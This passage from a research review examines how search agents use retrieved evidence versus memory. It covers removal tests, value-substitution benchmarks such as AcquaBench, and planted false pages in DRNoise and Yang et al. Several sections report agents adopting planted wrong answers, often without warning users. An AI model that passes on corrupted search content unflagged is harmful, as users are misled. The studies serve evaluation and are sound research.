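Khan and Bhuyan found a rate of only about one in seven, using a smaller model and counting every case. They also added a control without the copied words, which matters most when the altered passage is one the model already cited for something else. With such passages, Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 55%. Khan and Bhuyan found 79% to 90% when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, but the model cited those passages 100% of the time without the copied words, so the high rate came entirely from the choice of passages.

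Even a well-controlled version shows only that citations follow the answer's wording. Khan and Bhuyan note that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite one that now contains the words of its answer. An experimenter has to remove the cited source to find out whether the answer depends on it.

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested whether an agent's answers depended on the entries it cited while exploring a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and works joined by their relationships. On average, the agent visited about twelve entries per question and cited about two. It scored 76% on 25 questions that the model had failed to answer closed-book. Removing the cited entries lowered the score to 36%, while removing the same number of random uncited entries raised it to 84%, so the answers did depend on the cited evidence.

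The agent's citations did not list all the evidence its answers depended on. When Terrenzi and colleagues removed everything except the cited entries, the score fell from 76% to 68%. Two other versions of the agent had to pass checks on their citations before answering, which should have made the citations more reliable. Under the same test, their scores fell much further, from 80% to 28% and from 72% to 24%.

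Removing the entries that the agents had visited but not cited lowered the scores by 8 to 12 points, which is only two or three answers out of 25. Removing random entries raised one score by two answers, so chance could easily explain a drop of this size in any one version, although the scores fell in all three.

*ProvenAI* (2026) shows the same mismatch on a HotpotQA question. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, a model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two labeled articles. Removing one of those articles had little effect. Removing any of seven uncited documents changed either the answer or the citations. This is a single question, and a change in the citations alone doesn't mean that the answer depended on the removed document.

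Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, also compared removing cited evidence with removing random evidence. They tested small models that answer questions about videos and cite the part of the picture they rely on. The researchers blacked out the cited areas, then areas of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. In artificial videos of colliding objects, hiding the cited areas made 9.7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for the random areas. In videos of real scenes, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%.

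The models' citations for the real videos agreed with an object detector about where the named people and things were. But a citation covered only about two of the 16 frames the model saw, and the same person or object was usually visible in 14. When the researchers blacked out that person or object in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% for the matching control. Hiding one instance had left the others available, as with copies of a fact in a document.

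Some systems use a removal test to decide whether to answer. Yuan and colleagues describe one called EVICT, which covers the part of a page that a model cites and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, EVICT abstains, on the reasoning that the answer probably didn't come from the cited part.

This rule can reject a correct answer with a valid citation when the same fact appears elsewhere or the answer can be derived in more than one way. EVICT lists duplicated evidence as a known cause of false alarms. It also advises against using the method for questions about charts, where most answers that stay the same when the evidence is covered are correct.

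The rule can also accept an answer that came from memory, since an agent like the confirmer in the Harrowmere example may change its answer when the council page is missing. Blocking every copy of the fact would prevent the false alarms caused by duplicates, but not this error.

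## Changing the evidence or taking away the memory

An evidence-blocking ablation can't show whether documents contributed to an answer that the model could also give from memory. To avoid this problem, experimenters can change the documents to state a different answer and see which one the agent gives, or ask questions that the model can't answer from memory.

### Replacing the right value with a wrong one

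Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, built a test called AcquaBench around value substitution, which means replacing the correct value in a source with a matched incorrect one. They ran 135 HotpotQA questions in three conditions:

- **Authorized information only:** the agent searches the paragraphs that come with the question, including those that support the answer.
- **Correct value added:** one paragraph gains a sentence that states the answer.
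- **Incorrect value added:** the same paragraph gains the same sentence, but with a wrong value borrowed from another question and matched for type and length where possible.

One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. With only the authorized paragraphs, Llama-3.1-8B gave three wrong names. It answered correctly when the added sentence named Alain Robbe-Grillet, and answered "Oldham County" when the sentence named that instead.

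Each model tried every question with four search tools that returned the same documents in different formats, which made 540 runs per condition. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Authorized only | Correct value added | Incorrect value added | Correct minus authorized | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 | +18.0 | +25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 | +16.9 | +23.9 |
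| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 | +11.3 | +19.1 |

The gain over the authorized condition is the total effect of making the answer available, but part of it could come from adding a sentence, whatever that sentence said. The correct-value and incorrect-value conditions differ only in the value, so the added sentence alone can't explain the gap of 19.1 to 25.9 points between them. The models' success therefore depended on what the source stated.

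Luo and Peng point out that the gap combines the benefit of the correct value with the harm of the incorrect one. For Qwen2.5-32B, the correct value raised the score by 11.3 points and the incorrect value lowered it by 7.8. The harm makes up between 30% and 40% of each model's gap. Treating Qwen2.5-32B's full 19.1-point gap as retrieval's contribution would overstate it.

The experiment also lacks the closed-book and blocked conditions of a blocking experiment. Its baseline resembles full-access search because the authorized paragraphs contain enough to answer the question. When a model stayed correct despite the incorrect sentence, it may have relied on the other paragraphs or on memory.

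A second version used only 36 questions, and no single document stated the answer. One document reported that a film was dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed", and another explained that this code meant Sam Phillips. The gap was still 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B. But adding the correct value raised Qwen's score by only 4.2 points, which could be chance, so most of its gap came from the wrong value lowering its score.

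A third version shows how scoring can distort a substitution test. The added sentence gave the answer in another form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", and Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 10.5 points. The scoring program compared answers with the original wording, so some answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently.

### What following a planted value shows

Suppose an experimenter edits the Harrowmere council page so that it names Paul Renwick as the library's architect instead of Ines Toller. An agent with no memory of the library will answer "Renwick". An agent that remembers Toller may also answer "Renwick", because it gives the council's page more weight than its own memory. Both agents' answers change with the page, but the second agent also used its memory, and with the original page it might have recalled Toller before reading anything.

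The opposite result is easier to interpret. If every page names Renwick and the agent still answers "Toller", the name must have come from memory, provided no unedited copy remains. Abbas and colleagues relied on this inference when they counted answers that kept the original value.

Substitution also reveals something that deletion misses. This is how four agents might respond to the two changes:

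| Agent | Council page deleted | Council page names Renwick |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the architect and reads the page | A wrong answer or none | Renwick |
| Knows the name but copies the page if there is one | Toller | Renwick |
| Knows the name but wants a page to confirm it | A wrong answer or none | Renwick or no answer |
| Knows the name and disregards the page | Toller | Toller |

If an agent copies the architect's name from the page but could also recall it, its answer is overdetermined, because either source would be enough. Deleting the page doesn't distinguish this agent from one that ignores the page and answers from memory, but substituting a different name does. Neither change reliably distinguishes an agent that can't recall the name from one that can but looks for confirmation, but a closed-book test does.

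### Search results that contradict memory

Unlike AcquaBench, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks what its models knew beforehand. It tests 14 models on 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labeled by how quickly their answers change. The agents searched the web freely, but another model rewrote the results to include a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the wrong answer could be plausible (the former chancellor Olaf Scholz), unrelated ("11") or invented ("Teslan Fengrave").

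When the wrong answer appeared in their results, agents adopted it 68.0% of the time if it was plausible, 36.9% if it was invented and 12.6% if it was unrelated. An experimenter who plants an absurd value may therefore conclude that an agent doesn't depend on its sources, when the agent has only rejected that value.

Yang and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. A plausible wrong answer still replaced the right one 56.4% of the time. This override rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rate was between 33.3% and 40.0%.

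Deferring to a search result is often sensible, as when a model trained before an election reads a newer page about who won. But the override rate stayed above half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, an earlier space monkey, after reading the altered results.

The models' written reasoning confirms that an agent can use its memory and still follow a planted value. In the search runs where Qwen3-235B's reasoning version adopted the wrong answer, it mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of cases and stated the correct value in 28.5%. Some of those correct values may have come from results that escaped the rewriting, but others presumably came from memory. Across the search and code-execution tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted corrupted content included a warning to the user.

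### One false page among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) leaves the true documents in place and adds a single false one. Its 100 tasks use specially written business records, hidden among the documents of BrowseComp-Plus. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No record states the answer, but two separate sets of records each lead to Brindle Components. In the misleading condition, a short trade review names Orison Fabrication as the supplier.

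Adding the false page lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% to 26.0%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 both fell from above 80% to 1.0%. Most of the new wrong answers were the planted one. For example, GPT-5.4 gave the false value on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the false page.

Since these records are fictional, the models can't have remembered the answers. *DRNoise* therefore tests how an agent chooses between sources, not whether its answer came from search or memory. Like the blocking experiments, it shows that changing the index also changes how the agent searches. When the false page was included, GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that found a complete set of true records fell from 45% to 16%. The agent seems to have stopped searching once it found a page with an answer.

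It had usually seen some of the true evidence by then, because every run retrieved at least one true record. GPT-5.4 could also resolve most of the conflicts when it didn't have to search. It answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly when given all the records together with the false page.

The comparison is deliberately uneven because the agent can read the false answer in one sentence but must work out the true one from several records. In the single run that the experimenters used for follow-up tests, GPT-5.4 scored 12 out of 100 in the misleading condition. The score rose to 63 when they replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, and to 35 when they presented the false claim as an anonymous forum post. Telling the agent to verify its answer raised the score to 28, and warning it about summaries that conflict with the records raised it to 67.

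### Bound to memory or too trusting

*LiveBrowseComp* describes agents that rely on their own knowledge and use search to confirm it, while the agents in the substitution experiments believe what they read. These findings mostly concern different stages of a search, so they conflict less than they seem to.

An agent can take its search terms from memory and its final answer from a page. The query logs in the *LiveBrowseComp* pilot study concern the search terms. The study's low scores with supporting documents blocked suggest that the agent relies more on documents than on memory when choosing an answer.

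An agent that gives only answers stated on some page, like the confirmer in the Harrowmere example, would have both low blocked scores and high override rates. It would drop correct names that no page supports and adopt false ones that a page states.

The rule would also help explain why agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved in *LiveBrowseComp*, yet adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers in the study by Yang and colleagues. Many evidence documents contain only one clue, which the agent has to combine with others, but it can copy a planted value directly. The jump from 12 to 63 in *DRNoise* shows how much a direct statement can matter.

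This account is still a guess, because the experiments used different models and questions. A researcher could test it with questions that one model answers correctly closed-book, running the agent once with the supporting documents deleted and once with a wrong value in all of them. If the account is right, the agent should lose many of its remembered answers in both runs, whereas an agent that put its memory first would keep them.

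Making agents rely more on their memory would be only a partial remedy. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their prior knowledge, adoption of false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct search results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to check conflicts with further searches lowered adoption less, to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy.

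### Questions too recent to remember

The other approach leaves the evidence alone and makes memory useless. After their pilot study, the *LiveBrowseComp* researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on something published in the preceding 90 days. They started from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They dropped events that had received wide attention, since models might learn about those quickly through later training, and facts that might soon change, such as a film's total earnings.

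One question describes a film whose director also plays the lead, made by two production companies, one named after a 1970s budgeting method. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found a substitute for every recent page. They also discarded any question that one of three annotators solved within 30 minutes.

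All 11 models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, their average accuracy ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, so nearly all of their correct answers depended on what they found. This is good evidence that current agents can discover things they don't know, and against the strong claim that they only confirm what they remember.

Memory can still help a model answer these questions once it has begun searching. In another example, a recent software vulnerability leads to an older one in an email marketing tool, and the answer is the year of the older one, 2020. A model may well know about the older vulnerability from training, but it can't tell from the question alone which vulnerability is meant.

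### How much of the drop is lost memory

The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. They scored 13.8 to 35.8 points lower on the new questions, a wider range than the 25 to 40 points given in the abstract of *LiveBrowseComp*. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of memory, and their main evidence is a test with people. Annotators who had not written the questions tried both sets using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

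This makes it unlikely that the new questions are just much harder. The agents' scores also fit the memory explanation, since they are far above people's on BrowseComp but only about the same or somewhat better on the new questions. But similar solve rates don't rule out a real difference in difficulty. If the annotators had tried 100 questions from each set, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±13 points. Questions that are equally hard for people may also differ in difficulty for software that reads the web through one search service.

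The closed-book scores allow a rough check. If the whole drop came from answers that models already knew, then their scores on the new questions should match their scores on the BrowseComp questions they could *not* answer closed-book. Let *F* be a model's average accuracy with search on BrowseComp and *K* the share of questions it answered at least once closed-book. The known questions can contribute at most *K* to *F*, so on the remaining questions its accuracy is at least:

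(*F* − *K*) / (1 − *K*)

For GLM 5.1, this gives (68.0 − 23.3) / 76.7, or 58%. The table shows the results for the six models in the blocking experiment, in percent:

| Model | BrowseComp, all questions | BrowseComp, questions failed closed-book | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | at least 48 | 28.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | at least 58 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | at least 29 | 28.0 |
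| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | at least 51 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | at least 50 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | at least 50 | 38.3 |

Answers MiniMax already knew could explain its whole drop. The other five models did much better on old questions they couldn't answer closed-book than on new questions, so something else must have lowered their scores. The closed-book scores may cover only the BrowseComp-Plus questions, which would shift these figures somewhat, but the differences are mostly around 20 points.

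Partial knowledge could account for some of the rest. A model that can't name the Harrowmere architect may still know which towns had breweries in former libraries, and so search in the right places. It has fewer such leads for events from the past 90 days. Guiding a search this way would still be an effect of memory, but a closed-book test doesn't measure it.

Uneven web coverage is another possible cause. A fact from several years ago has had time to spread to encyclopedias, archives and other websites, while a fact from last month may appear on a single page that the search service has barely indexed. The researchers probably made this difference larger by selecting obscure events. They acknowledge that results depend on the search service, and they used only one.

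The subjects also differ, since BrowseComp was not built from databases of vulnerabilities and earthquakes, and models' scores vary widely by topic. Kimi-K2.5 scored 66.7% on sports questions and 21.8% on entertainment, while GLM 5.0 scored 35.0% on sports and 52.1% on entertainment. Some of these categories may contain few questions, so the differences could be noisy, but a different mix of topics could easily change a model's overall score.

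The researchers also argue that the new questions change the rankings. BrowseComp's rank correlation is 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with the new questions. Much of the change comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Calculated from the published scores, BrowseComp's rank correlation with the new questions is 0.77 including DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.92 excluding it. The top four models on the new questions are within about three points of each other, which is too close to rank them confidently with 335 questions.

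Two further experiments could separate the causes. Researchers could use the same six databases to write questions about equally obscure events from several years ago. If scores stayed low, the type of question would be the likely reason. They could also run the same models on the existing questions a year later. The models' memories would not have changed, so any improvement would come from better web coverage of the events.

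### A Wikipedia with one route to each name

Recent questions become outdated as newer models learn the answers. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controls the evidence instead. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions and an edited copy of Wikipedia in which each step of a search depends on the one before.

One question asks who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is. The intended route goes from Kane's page to his brother Chad, from Chad's page to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole's page to her husband, Graham Cornes. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Song and colleagues say they hide each name on the route everywhere except on the page before it. So an agent can't find Graham by searching for Kane, and it can find Nicole's name only on Chad's page.

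This resembles an evidence-blocking ablation that deletes every copy of a fact except one, and it makes the logs much more informative. On the ordinary web, an agent that names Graham could have read the name almost anywhere. In the edited Wikipedia, an agent that names him without opening Nicole's page must have remembered, inferred or guessed the name. If it did open the page, it may still have known the name already. The 2025 version's claim that success "guarantees full path discovery" is too strong, because the model can still use what it learned in training when pages are masked.

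To limit the role of memory, Song and colleagues kept a question only if Qwen3-235B could not answer it without evidence, could answer it with all the evidence, and failed when any one piece was missing. People then reviewed about 450 of the surviving questions and rejected more than half. But the filter used only one model, so some of the 25 models in the main test may know answers that Qwen didn't. A closed-book test of each model would show how many questions it can answer without evidence.

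The scoring is meant to credit both what an agent retrieves and what it remembers. For each link on the route, the benchmark checks whether the agent opened the page that contains it. If not, the benchmark prompts the model to fill in the link from memory, for example "Kane Cornes has brother ___?". A question counts as "knowledge sufficient" if opened pages and memory together cover every link, or if a judge model can answer it from the pages the agent visited. A second measure, the search score, also counts questions that the agent answered correctly without meeting this standard, as long as it searched and took no more steps than the intended route. An agent that reads about Chad and then remembers who his father is gets credit in this way.

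By this measure, GPT-5 had the knowledge it needed, either in its context or in its weights, for 79.0% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. The best score was 56.0%, from OpenAI's o3-Pro.

The measure can also miss knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24.0% of the questions correctly but, by this measure, had sufficient knowledge for only 16.0%. A model may know who Kane's father is without knowing the name of his stepmother, and asking about each link on the route won't reveal this. The measure can also overstate the knowledge available during a search, because a model that can fill in a blank when asked directly may not recall the same fact while searching.

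Song and colleagues also gave models only the useful pages they had visited, without the rest of the search. They call a model "led astray" if it had the knowledge and could answer from these pages but had failed in its own run. The rate was 32.9% for GPT-5 and 59.6% for o4-mini. This supports one explanation for the low blocked scores in *LiveBrowseComp*, which is that failed searches and irrelevant pages can make an agent miss a question it could otherwise answer. However, the models in WebDetective had also found useful pages, which an agent in a blocked search does not have.

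Hiding Graham's name on Nicole's page as well would make WebDetective equivalent to a gold-only deletion, with the route intact up to the last step. Comparing these runs with closed-book runs would show how often models remember an answer only after the documents have led them close to it.
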